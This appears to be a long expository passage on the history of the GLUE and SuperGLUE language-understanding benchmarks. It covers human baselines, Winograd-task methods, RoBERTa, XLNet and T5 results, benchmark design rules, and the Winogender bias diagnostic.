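The models outscored the human workers on the two paraphrase tasks and QNLI. The gap was widest on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where BERT led by 8.9 points in accuracy and 12.6 in F1. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing short instructions that matched the QQP labels, and they did not have the guidelines the data set's makers had used. The workers had 20 labelled pairs from which to learn the unwritten rules, compared with BERT's 364,000.

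To see how much unclear labels had lowered the workers' score, Nangia and Bowman also scored only the items on which all five workers agreed. The human score on these items was 93.7. This selection favours people, since it removes the items on which they disagreed. BERT's score on the same items rose only from 80.5 to 83.5, so the gap between people and BERT widened from 6.6 points to 10.2.

The human score of 87.1 is also a low estimate because five linguistics PhD students had earlier reached 71.3 on CoLA by majority vote, against 66.4 for the crowdworkers. However, a majority vote of five people is usually more accurate than one person, so 87.1 is not the score of a typical individual.

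Finally, they gave BERT something closer to the workers' position by fine-tuning it on fewer examples.

| BERT's training examples per task | Aggregate | MNLI (matched) | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 70.1 |
| At most 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 69.2 |
| At most 1,000 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 86.6 | 65.6 |
| At most 500 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 85.7 | 61.5 |

With 500 training examples, BERT lost 12 points and fell below the launch score of 70.0. Its score dropped least on QNLI, possibly because the sentences in that task come from Wikipedia, which BERT had already processed in pre-training. The workers had seen only one twenty-fifth as many examples, although they had used English all their lives. Nangia and Bowman concluded that GLUE left little room for further improvement and that learning from small training sets was a better target for future tests.

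### The WNLI breakthrough

At the time of that study, no system had beaten the constant answer on WNLI. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues were the first to do so, in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which also appeared in May 2019. They changed both the form of the question and the training data.

Kocijan and colleagues turned WNLI's separate judgements back into a choice between candidates. In the example of Joan thanking Susan, their method hides the pronoun and lets BERT compute how probable "Joan" and "Susan" are in its place, which is the kind of prediction BERT learned in pre-training. If the name in WNLI's second sentence is the most probable candidate, the answer is "entailment". In fine-tuning, they minimised

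L = −log P(c₁) + α · max(0, log P(c₂) − log P(c₁) + β)

where c₁ is the correct candidate and c₂ the wrong one. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct candidate. The second is a penalty that disappears once the correct candidate leads the wrong one by a margin β. They set α to 20 and β to 0.2.

They did not train on WNLI's own training and development sets, where some examples share a first sentence. Instead, they used about 1,300 pronoun sentences from an older and easier collection, and 2.4 million more that they generated from Wikipedia by finding sentences in which a noun occurs twice and hiding the second occurrence. In a sample of 200 generated examples, they judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy and 8.5% impossible to solve.

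| BERT fine-tuned on | WNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 65.8 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 71.2 |
| Pronoun sentences | 71.9 |
| Wikipedia sentences, then pronoun sentences | 74.7 |

The rise from 71.9% to 74.7% is four more correct answers on 146 test pairs, so the benefit of adding the Wikipedia data is uncertain. The effect of the data's structure was clearer on the original Winograd schemas. The model scored 70.3% when trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, and 66.3% when trained on only one sentence from each pair.

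Scores near 90 came a few weeks later, from stronger systems that built on the idea. He, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*, reached 89% by combining a model that fills in the hidden word with one that compares the meaning of the pronoun and the candidate. XLNet reached 90.4 with the loss function of Kocijan and colleagues. RoBERTa used the same loss function and scored 89.0 with only the supplied training examples, as reformatted for SuperGLUE. The extra data started the rise but was not necessary for scores near 90. The successful entries all compared candidates instead of judging each sentence pair alone.

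*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several fine-tuned models had passed 90% on Winograd schemas by the end of 2019. WNLI had earlier seemed to be the one task on which neural networks were making no progress.

### XLNet and the lead over people

BERT predicts its hidden words independently of one another. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", it predicts each from "is a city". *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) instead predicts the words of a passage one at a time in a random order, so that "York" can draw on "New" if "New" came first. Over many random orders, the model learns to predict each word using context from both sides. XLNet is about the same size as the larger version of BERT.

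It scored 88.4, which was 7.9 points above BERT. The gains fell as follows:

- WNLI rose from 65.1 to 90.4, worth 2.8 points of the aggregate.
- RTE rose from 70.1 to 86.3, worth 1.8 points.
- CoLA rose from 60.5 to 67.8, worth 0.8 points.
- The other six tasks together added about 2.5 points.

XLNet beat the human baseline by 1.3 points, less than half of what it gained from WNLI. With the constant answer on WNLI, it would have scored 85.6, which is 1.5 points below the human baseline. The MT-DNN ensemble would also have fallen below the baseline, from 87.6 to 84.9.

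People still scored 5.5 points higher than XLNet on WNLI, however, so that task does not explain XLNet's overall lead. Without WNLI, XLNet averages about 88 on the other eight tasks and the crowdworkers about 86. A good part of that difference comes from QQP, where BigBird already led people by 11 points. That gap is worth 1.2 points of the aggregate, nearly as much as XLNet's whole lead. Whether machines had overtaken people on GLUE in the summer of 2019 thus depended heavily on WNLI's 146 pronoun examples and on QQP, a paraphrase task whose rules the workers had no way to learn.

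Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) took the score as a sign that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, and introduced SuperGLUE in response. They also reported that the leading models had reached an R3 of only 0.42 on GLUE's diagnostic set, while experts had averaged 0.80. Models had improved on double negation since GLUE's launch but still struggled with restrictive modifiers. They did worse than chance on "or" and on reversed entailment, as in the squirrel example.

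### What GLUE fixed and what it left open

The organisers scored every GLUE entry on the same test sentences and private labels, using the same metrics and formula, and supplied the same training sets. Entrants chose nearly everything else, and by 2019 their entries differed widely. The figures for XLNet are from Yang and colleagues, and those for RoBERTa are from *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019).

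| | BERT (larger) | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 340 million | Similar | 355 million |
| Pre-training text | 13 to 16 GB | 126 GB | 160 GB |
| Passages processed in pre-training | About 0.26 billion | About 1 billion | About 4 billion |
| Models per task in the GLUE entry | One | An ensemble | Five to seven |
| Labelled data from other GLUE tasks | None | The four largest, for the small tasks | MNLI, for RTE, STS-B and MRPC |
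| QNLI method | Yes or no for each pair | Ranking | Ranking |
| GLUE score | 80.5 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

The number of passages is training steps times passages per step, so it includes repeats. It is a rough measure of compute for models of equal size. Training XLNet took two and a half days on 512 of Google's specialised chips. The first fifth of RoBERTa's final training schedule took about a day on 1,024 graphics processors.

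Ranking had been the problem with the first release of QNLI, and entrants used it again on the second. They collected candidate answers for each question from the data and compared them with each other instead of judging each one separately. Liu, Ott and colleagues write that this "significantly simplifies the task" and makes the result not directly comparable with BERT's. RoBERTa scored 94.7 on the QNLI development set when it judged each answer separately, and 98.9 on the test set with ranking and an ensemble.

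Pre-training text could also favour a particular test. RoBERTa's pre-training text included 31 GB of web pages that earlier researchers had selected because their story-like style resembled that of Winograd schemas. The rules allowed this, and a reader of the ranking would have no reason to suspect it.

### RoBERTa as a controlled comparison

Liu, Ott and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, repeated BERT's pre-training to measure the effect of each choice. They kept BERT's architecture and its task of predicting hidden words. They dropped the task of judging whether two passages belong together, picked new words to hide each time a passage came up, used a larger vocabulary and processed about 8,000 passages per step instead of 256. On a small model, each of these changes altered MNLI accuracy by less than a percentage point.

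They then trained the large model, adding one change at a time. The scores are development-set accuracies of models fine-tuned on a single task, with no ensembles.

| Model | Text | Steps | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 1,000,000 (small) | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 1,000,000 (small) | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| XLNet | 126 GB | 500,000 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, new recipe | 16 GB | 100,000 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
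| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 100,000 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, longer | 160 GB | 300,000 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, longer still | 160 GB | 500,000 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

MNLI accuracy rose by 3.6 points from BERT to the final RoBERTa. The new training recipe accounted for 2.4 points, ten times as much text for 0.3 and five times as many training steps for 0.9. BERT had not been trained enough. RoBERTa, which kept BERT's masked-word objective, also scored higher than XLNet with its new objective, 89.0 to 88.4, when both were trained on the same books and Wikipedia text.

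Even the 100,000-step RoBERTa used more compute than BERT on the same text. At 8,000 passages per step, it processed about three times as many passages, so part of the 2.4 points came from longer training. The comparison with XLNet has the same weakness, and XLNet did better in a comparison of smaller models with equal text and an equal number of passages. It scored 85.6 to 85.8 on MNLI, against 85.2 for the best version of BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues remark that rival methods might also improve with more tuning. Their experiment shows that the leaderboard gap between BERT and XLNet did not measure the value of XLNet's new objective, but it does not show that the objective had no value.

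On the GLUE leaderboard, RoBERTa's overall score was 0.1 points higher than XLNet's, a little more than one extra correct answer on WNLI would add. RoBERTa scored 1.9 points higher on RTE and 1.4 points lower on WNLI, a difference of two answers out of WNLI's 146.

RoBERTa took first place with several separately fine-tuned models for each task, while most of the other top entries relied on training across tasks. Only RoBERTa's models for RTE, STS-B and MRPC started from a model already fine-tuned on another task, MNLI. Wang and colleagues had designed GLUE so that a good score should require knowledge shared across the tasks, and in RoBERTa nearly all of that knowledge came from pre-training.

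### The argument over data and compute

At the end of June 2019, between the releases of XLNet and RoBERTa, the language-processing researcher Anna Rogers published a blog post called "How the Transformers broke NLP leaderboards". According to *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019), Rogers objected that leaderboards rank models only by their task scores, regardless of the data, compute or training time used. Rogers wrote that "More data & compute = SOTA" (state of the art, the best result so far) "is NOT research news". If a leaderboard ranks models this way, readers cannot tell whether a high rank comes from a better idea or a bigger budget.

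According to the same summary, start-ups, small companies and independent researchers cannot afford to train such models or reproduce the results, so they cannot compete for the top places.

The post set off a long discussion, which Rogers summarized in July. The participants included Yoav Goldberg, Jason Weston, Alexis Conneau and Samuel Bowman, a co-author of GLUE.

One view is that a leaderboard should compare finished systems, and that the paper about a system should explain why it wins. Yang and colleagues write that the GLUE leaderboard "is not intended for ablation study", meaning experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. They submitted only their best systems to it and ran their controlled comparisons on development data, using small models trained on the same text. This approach works only if the paper exists and reports the necessary experiments.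 ALICE had no paper in April 2019. BERT had one, but it took a second team to discover how undertrained the model had been.

Models also rose in the ranking by means other than scale. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues attribute the progress on GLUE to growing models, compute and data, but they also credit better architectures and list methods that improve a model after pre-training. MT-DNN is the best example, since it gained 3.2 points over BERT between October 2018 and April 2019 without any new pre-training.

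Google's release of BERT partly answers the complaint about access, because anyone could then build on the model. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Kocijan and colleagues, who mostly worked at Oxford, used eight graphics processors and the public BERT model to make progress on WNLI, where earlier models had stalled. Still, companies with stronger pre-trained models made most of the 2.8-point gain that followed, and a university team could not have checked BERT's training recipe the way Facebook did.

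RoBERTa is the best evidence for Rogers's main point. It led the ranking in July with BERT's architecture and main objective, and the RoBERTa paper says the result raises questions about the importance of new architectures and objectives compared with "more mundane details like dataset size and training time". Rogers and the defenders of leaderboards could both cite it. The paper's experiments showed where RoBERTa's gains came from, which the ranking alone could not have done.

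A year later, *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) extended the criticism from explanation to incentives. It argues that leaderboards such as GLUE's had helped to produce more accurate models, but that the focus on performance had led the field to neglect other things it values, such as fairness and energy efficiency. An ensemble of seven models per task, for example, takes seven times as much computation to run as a single model, but GLUE's scoring did not penalize this.

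## The design of SuperGLUE, 2019

The six researchers who created GLUE built SuperGLUE, a second English benchmark suite, with Nikita Nangia, who had measured the human baseline on GLUE, and Yada Pruksachatkun. It keeps GLUE's general form but has eight tasks instead of nine, and they are harder. Wang and colleagues wanted "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" in understanding English.

### Choosing the tasks

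This time the organisers asked the research community to propose tasks, and about 30 proposals came in. They judged them by six criteria:

- Substance: the task tests whether a system can understand and reason about English texts.
- Difficulty: current systems cannot do it, but most college-educated English speakers can. This excludes tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes.
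- Evaluability: an automatic metric agrees well with human judgement. Some text-generation tasks fail here.
- Public data: training data already exists, and preferably the test labels are private.
- Format: inputs and outputs are fairly simple, so that entrants do not spend their effort on a special architecture for one task.
- Licence: researchers may use and redistribute the data.

SuperGLUE excluded many proposed tasks because of their licences, because their formats were too complicated, or because they were too easy. Access to most medical data sets requires special credentials. QuAC, a collection of question-and-answer dialogues, differed too much in format from the other tasks.

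For the remaining candidates, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, hired crowdworkers to do the same task and compared the scores. They rejected tasks that people could not do without long training and tasks on which BERT came too close to people. Among the rejected tasks were these:

| Rejected task | What the system decides | Metric | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Do two sentences with much the same words mean the same? | Accuracy | 91.9 | 84 |
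| Quora Insincere Questions | Is the question insincere? | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Empathetic Reactions | How much empathy and distress does a reaction to a news story show? | Pearson correlation | 45 and 55 | 45 and 35 |
| GAP | Which of two names does a pronoun refer to, if either? | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing (simplified) | Does a given tag fit a phrase? | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Is a search query a well-formed question? | Accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 |

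The largest human lead here is 6.1 points. On every task that Wang and colleagues accepted, BERT trailed people by at least 10.5.

Poor instructions can also lower human scores, as with the Quora paraphrases in GLUE. Wang and colleagues concede that their human scores depend on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. The filter could therefore reject a sound task that the workers had misunderstood. It also kept only tasks on which BERT did poorly, so BERT was certain to score badly at launch.

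SuperGLUE kept the two hardest GLUE tasks, RTE and the Winograd schemas. By July 2019 XLNet had cut the human lead to 7.3 points on RTE and 5.5 on the Winograd schemas. Measured with XLNet instead of BERT, the Winograd task would have had a smaller gap than Query Well-Formedness, which was rejected. Wang and colleagues kept the two GLUE tasks because they expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close.

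### The eight tasks

| Task | What the system decides | Source of the text | Training | Development | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | Google queries, Wikipedia | 9,427 | 3,270 | 3,245 | Accuracy |
| CommitmentBank (CB) | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | News, fiction, conversation | 250 | 57 | 250 | Accuracy and F1 |
| Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) | Which of two sentences is the cause or effect? | Blogs, a photography encyclopedia | 400 | 100 | 500 | Accuracy |
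| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question are true? | Seven kinds, including news and fiction | 5,100 | 953 | 1,800 | F1 and exact match |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap? | CNN, Daily Mail | 101,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | F1 and exact match |
| RTE | Entailment or not? | News, Wikipedia | 2,500 | 278 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| Word-in-Context (WiC) | Does a word have the same sense in two texts? | Dictionaries and word databases | 6,000 | 638 | 1,400 | Accuracy |
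| Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) | Does the pronoun refer to the marked noun? | Winograd schemas; fiction books for the test | 554 | 104 | 146 | Accuracy |

The SuperGLUE paper contains two errors about dataset sizes. It lists 300 test examples for RTE, but the copy that Hugging Face distributes has 3,000, the same as in GLUE. It also describes the MultiRC figures as numbers of answers, but they must be numbers of questions, because the *super_glue* data page for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 27,243 answer options in the training set, about five for each of the 5,100 items in the paper.

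GLUE's inputs were single sentences or pairs of sentences. Four SuperGLUE tasks depart clearly from that pattern.

BoolQ uses questions that people typed into Google for their own purposes, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is "is barq's root beer a pepsi product". The paragraph names the Coca-Cola Company as the drink's bottler but does not mention Pepsi, so the system has to infer that the answer is "no".

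MultiRC questions require facts from several sentences. In one story, Susan invites five friends to a party. The first friend cannot come because she is sick, but on the day all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. Three of the five suggested answers are true ("Yes, she recovered", "Yes" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party") and two are false. A system that accepts two of the true answers and rejects the other three options has judged four of the five correctly, so it gets partial credit in the F1 score over all options. It scores 0 on exact match for the question, because that metric requires all five judgements to be right.

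ReCoRD gives the system a news article and another sentence with one name removed. The system must fill the gap with a name from the article. For example, an article about Puerto Rico's vote for statehood comes with a sentence about people who can say they did not vote for the winners when discussing "the ___ presidency". The correct answer is "US".

WiC tests single words. "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows" use "board" in different senses, so the answer is "no".

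CB and COPA are closer to GLUE in form but have very little training data. CB tests whether a writer or speaker is committed to a clause inside a larger sentence. A speaker who asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?" has not claimed that they are, so "they are setting a trend" is neutral, meaning neither entailed nor contradicted. Few CB examples are neutral, so a model could fail on that label and still have high accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore average accuracy with the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels. Always choosing the most common label scores 48.4 on accuracy and 21.7 on the mean F1.

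In COPA, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut".

Three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples, and only ReCoRD has more than 10,000, so models rely on knowledge from pre-training even more than they did on GLUE.

The conference's published reviews of the SuperGLUE paper cover a draft with six tasks, without BoolQ and ReCoRD. One reviewer warned that the less uniform format might put off researchers drawn to GLUE by its simplicity. Another asked whether there was a deeper reason for choosing these tasks than that they were "more difficult", and whether tasks that test overlapping abilities would bias the average. In the final paper, Wang and colleagues still select tasks by difficulty, and they weight all tasks equally in the average because they had no fair criterion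 for weighting them differently.

### Rebuilding the Winograd task

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Winograd task to remove the sentence overlap that had made WNLI's development set unreliable. They went back to the original schemas, added similar problems from the organisation Commonsense Reasoning, and put each sentence in only one of the training, development and test sets.

They also dropped the second sentence. A WSC item is one text with a marked pronoun and a marked noun, and the system decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun. In one example, Mark told Pete many lies about himself, which Pete put in his book, and the text continues, "He should have been more truthful." If "Pete" is the marked noun, the answer is "no".

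The development set still differs from the test set. Its items are schemas in which changing one word changes the answer, while the test items come from fiction books, are more straightforward and contain more nouns to choose from. Development scores are therefore an imperfect guide to test scores, but they are no longer misleading.

Like WNLI, the new format requires a yes-or-no answer about one candidate rather than a choice between several. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), including Bowman, a co-author of both suites, studied what entrants gained by turning the task back into a choice. They started from the jump on the SuperGLUE leaderboard from BERT's 64% to RoBERTa's 89%. SuperGLUE's BERT baseline combines the vectors of the pronoun and the marked noun and outputs yes or no. The RoBERTa entry instead used a separate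 program to find the other nouns in the sentence and then picked the most probable one for the pronoun's place.

Liu, Huang and colleagues compared these two methods and four intermediate ones, running each 60 times with different settings. With RoBERTa as the model throughout, the yes-or-no method scored 80 on the test set and the RoBERTa entry's method scored 86, a difference of about nine answers out of 146. On the development set, where they could compare all 60 runs, accuracy rose by 21.1% with RoBERTa and by 10.5% with BERT. Some methods' results ranged from random guessing to top scores, depending on settings and luck.

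Part of the leap thus came from the form of the question. The program that finds the other nouns brings large gains "without significantly changing the reasoning ability of the model", as Liu, Huang and colleagues put it. They advised future organisers either to supply the list of candidates to everyone or to forbid its use. However, their evidence on the effect of multiple choice alone is mixed, because the format did not help on WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar problems.

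### The rules

Any system that can produce predictions for all eight tasks may enter, and it may use a separate model for each, as in GLUE. The rules cover the test data and credit to other researchers:

- A user may submit twice a day and six times a month. GLUE's limit of two a day allows about 60 a month. The lower limit means that entrants learn less about the private labels from their scores.
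- Entrants must use SuperGLUE's own copies of the data sets, since other public versions divide the examples differently and could put test items in the training data.
- Entrants may not use the unlabelled test sentences to develop a system.
- A system may not share information between test items.
- Entrants may not train on the dictionary data from which the labels of WiC came.
- Entrants must name and cite every data set they use, including the ones in SuperGLUE. The organisers enforce this for papers listed on the leaderboard.

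SuperGLUE bans systems from sharing information across test items, which rules out the ranking method that entrants had used on QNLI. A system may still compare the options within one COPA or ReCoRD item.

An earlier version of the paper also required a short description or a link to a paper for an entry to appear on the public leaderboard, and a full paper for anonymous entries.

Otherwise, entrants may use any public or private data. SuperGLUE thus leaves data, model size, ensembles and compute as uncontrolled as GLUE did.

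Wang and colleagues also released jiant, a software toolkit that contains their baselines. It supports pre-trained models such as GPT and BERT, joint training on several tasks, and training in stages, where a model learns a related task before the target task. Teams could therefore start from working code, but they did not have to use the same code as their competitors.

### The launch results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger BERT model for each task. For BoolQ, CB and RTE, they also tried training BERT first on MNLI, GLUE's largest inference task. For COPA, they tried training it first on SWAG, a data set in which a system chooses the most plausible continuation of a situation. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average. The human figures come from crowdworkers or from earlier papers on the tasks.

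| Task | Commonest answer | BERT | BERT with related training | People | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 10.0 |
| CB | 35.1 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 |
| MultiRC | 30.7 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 |
| ReCoRD | 33.0 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 91.5 | 19.8 |
| RTE | 50.3 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 14.6 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 |
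| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 35.7 |
| Aggregate score | 47.1 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 18.3 |

Training on related datasets added 2.5 points to the aggregate score, mostly through gains on CB and RTE, which have the same form as MNLI. The gain on COPA was 3.2 points, though the paper's text gives it as 8, which fits the scores in an earlier version.

The largest gap between BERT and people is on WSC, where people answered every question correctly and BERT got one fewer right than a system that always answers "no". Wang and colleagues attribute BERT's result to the small training set and the lack of additional data. WSC accounts for about a quarter of the overall gap, and COPA, where people also scored perfectly, accounts for roughly another sixth.

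These baselines were weaker than the best systems of the time. In May 2019, the best published scores were 84.4 on COPA, 10.6 points above the launch baseline, and 82.7 on RTE. XLNet had reached 90.4 on WNLI, whose test items also came from fiction books. The real room for improvement in the summer of 2019 was therefore smaller than 18.3 points.

Wang and colleagues predicted that the gaps would be hard to close. An earlier version of the paper was more cautious and called the gap "not massive", even though they had picked the hardest of the proposed tasks. They took this as a sign that models like BERT were fairly good at understanding sentences that weren't designed to trick them. GLUE had launched with about the same gap, 17 points, between its best baseline and the later human score, and models had closed it in little more than a year.

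### The broad diagnostic set

One of SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets is GLUE's hand-made collection of sentence pairs, which Wang and colleagues kept because the best models still did badly on it. SuperGLUE does not include MNLI, so entrants label the pairs with the classifier they trained on RTE instead. RTE has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" are merged into "not entailment", and the metric becomes the ordinary Matthews correlation.

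Crowdworkers reached a correlation of 0.77 and an accuracy of 88% on this set. BERT's correlation was 0.23, and BERT with related training reached 0.38. The difference shows how much the result depends on training data. The first model was trained on RTE's 2,500 pairs, while the second was trained on MNLI's 393,000 pairs first. Scores on the GLUE and SuperGLUE versions of the set are not comparable because the labels and the training data both changed.

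*Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* (Bowman, 2020) used two examples from the set to argue that language understanding remained unsolved. "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends". The sentences have the same structure, so a system needs to know what people eat to tell them apart. T5, a larger model from Google, was still ten points behind people on the whole set.

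### Winogender

The other diagnostic set, Winogender, tests whether a pronoun's gender affects a system's reading of a sentence when it should not. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote 120 sentence templates about 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and "she" is the paramedic. In its partner, the paramedic performs CPR even though she was already dead, and "she" is the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" does not change the answer. Crowdworkers confirmed the intended answer by majority vote for 718 of the 720 sentences made from the templates.

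Of the three programs that Rudinger and colleagues tested, an older rule-based one gave different answers for the male and female versions of 68% of the sentence pairs, a statistical one for 28% and a neural network for 13%. The programs' errors followed stereotypes about jobs. About 38.5% of managers in the United States were women, but none of the programs ever matched a female pronoun to "manager".

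SuperGLUE uses a version that turns the sentences into NLI pairs, with only male and female pronouns. It has 356 items, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "super_glue"*, or 178 pairs that differ only in gender. The website reports two numbers:

- accuracy, the share of the 356 items that the system gets right
- gender parity score, the share of the 178 pairs for which it gives the same answer to both versions

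| System | Gender parity score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 97.8 | 51.7 |
| BERT with related training | 99.4 | 51.4 |
| People | 99.3 | 99.7 |

A system that always answers "entailment" gets a parity score of 100 without using anything in the sentence, because it gives the same answer to both versions of every pair. BERT scored 97.8, which means its answer changed in only four pairs. This is not evidence of fairness, because BERT's accuracy was 51.7, and a system that cannot find the pronoun's referent has little chance to show a preference for men or women in particular jobs.

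The parity score becomes informative as accuracy rises. Both versions of a pair have the same correct answer, so whenever a system answers them differently, exactly one of its answers is wrong. The share of pairs with different answers therefore cannot exceed twice the error rate:

100 − parity ≤ 2 × (100 − accuracy)

At 90% accuracy, parity lies between 80 and 100. A score near 80 means nearly all the errors depend on gender, and a score near 100 means hardly any do. By 2020 models were good enough for the measure to work, and Bowman reported that T5 was ten times as likely as people to be confused by an irrelevant gender cue.

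Rudinger and colleagues wrote that their test can show that a system is biased but cannot prove that it is unbiased, and Wang and colleagues repeat the warning. The test's sentences concern only occupations, and SuperGLUE's version omits the original's sentences with "they".

In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) also found faults in the sentences, including typing errors and pairs of templates that were not parallel. Object forms such as "him" and "her" occurred in only 4 of the 120 templates, although all the systems they tested resolved these less accurately than "he" or "his". They corrected the templates, added new ones to balance the forms and included the newer pronoun "xe". Nine systems of the time scored on average 10 points lower on the new set than on the original. Some of that drop comes from the harder pronouns and not from the corrections, but the original sentences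 had still made systems look better at resolving pronouns than they were.

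## Scores above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, 2019 to 2022

SuperGLUE's best baseline model scored 18.3 points below the human baseline of 89.8, and the organisers expected this gap to be hard to close. Facebook's RoBERTa closed 13.1 of those points in the summer of 2019, and Google's T5 closed another 4.7 that autumn. Two systems passed the human baseline around the turn of 2021. Current models are much stronger than any of the systems below.

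| System | Team | Date | Parameters | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with related training | SuperGLUE's organisers | 2019 | 340 million | 71.5 |
| RoBERTa | Facebook | July 2019 | 355 million | 84.6 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 89.3 |
| GPT-3, without fine-tuning | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 71.8 |
| Human baseline | | 2019 | | 89.8 |
| T5 + Meena | Google | December 2020 | 11 billion | 90.2 |
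| DeBERTa, ensemble | Microsoft | January 2021 | 1.5 billion per model | 90.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 2021 | 10 billion | 90.6 |
| ST-MoE-32B | Google | 2022 | 269 billion | 91.2 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 540 billion | 90.4 |
| Vega v2 | JD | October 2022 | 6 billion | 91.3 |

### RoBERTa and T5

RoBERTa's largest gains over the best launch baseline were on WSC (24.7 points), MultiRC (21.4), ReCoRD (18.7) and COPA (16.8). These four tasks accounted for 10.2 of the 13.1 points it gained in the overall score, though some of the WSC gain came from turning the task back into a choice between nouns. On WiC, the word-sense task, RoBERTa gained only 0.4.

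T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. The input names the task and gives the example, and the model writes the answer in words, so the same network can classify, answer questions and translate without a special output layer for each task. Google pre-trained it on a large cleaned collection of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives its SuperGLUE score as 88.9, and the leaderboard later showed 89.3. Size mattered a good deal, since the smaller version with 3 billion parameters scored 86.4.

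T5 scored 8.9 points above the human baseline on MultiRC and 2.3 points above it on ReCoRD. "Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer", the paper that introduced T5, suggests that the metrics for these two reading tasks may favour machine-made answers.

### GPT-3's result without fine-tuning

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE without changing its weights. For each task, the prompt held a description, 32 solved examples and one new item, and GPT-3 continued the text with an answer. It therefore used 256 labelled examples across the eight tasks, while other entrants could use all of the roughly 125,000 in the SuperGLUE training sets.

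GPT-3 scored 71.8, almost the same as the best BERT baseline, but the two models did well on different tasks. For tasks with two metrics, the table shows their average.

| Task | BERT with related training | GPT-3 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 76.4 | 91.2 |
| CB | 87.6 | 63.8 | 95.4 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC | 47.1 | 53.0 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD | 71.7 | 90.7 | 93.8 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
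| WiC | 69.5 | 49.4 | 76.9 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 80.1 | 93.8 |

GPT-3 did well where the answer is the most natural way to continue or complete a text, as in COPA and ReCoRD. It did badly on CB, RTE and WiC, where a system has to compare two pieces of text, and on WiC it did no better than chance.

The leaderboard listed each entry's aggregate score but not the number of labelled examples behind it. GPT-3 scored level with BERT and some 17 points below T5, but this does not show that it was a weak model or that its 175 billion parameters brought no benefit, because the two kinds of entry measured different abilities. Fine-tuned entries show how well a model does a task after training on it, while GPT-3's entry showed how well one unchanged network could do eight tasks after seeing a few examples of each. GLUE's designers had hoped for systems that share knowledge across tasks in roughly this way,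 but the ranking did not reflect it.

Even among entries that used few labels, GPT-3 did not have the highest score. *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists two higher-scoring systems that fine-tuned far smaller models on a few examples, iPET at 75.4 and ADAPET at 76.0.

Scores from prompting also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-3 scored 92.0 on COPA when given 32 solved examples, but ChatGPT, a later OpenAI model, scored only 58.0 in early 2023 when given none.

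### Passing 89.8

Wang, Yu and colleagues at Google had a model like GPT-3 write training examples instead of labelling existing ones. They did this because film sites often print the rating above the review, so a model trained on web text has more practice writing a review to fit a rating than naming the rating of a given review. The prompt contained up to 32 unlabelled examples and a description of the desired label, and the model wrote a new example to match. The team then fine-tuned T5 on these synthetic examples together with the original training data.

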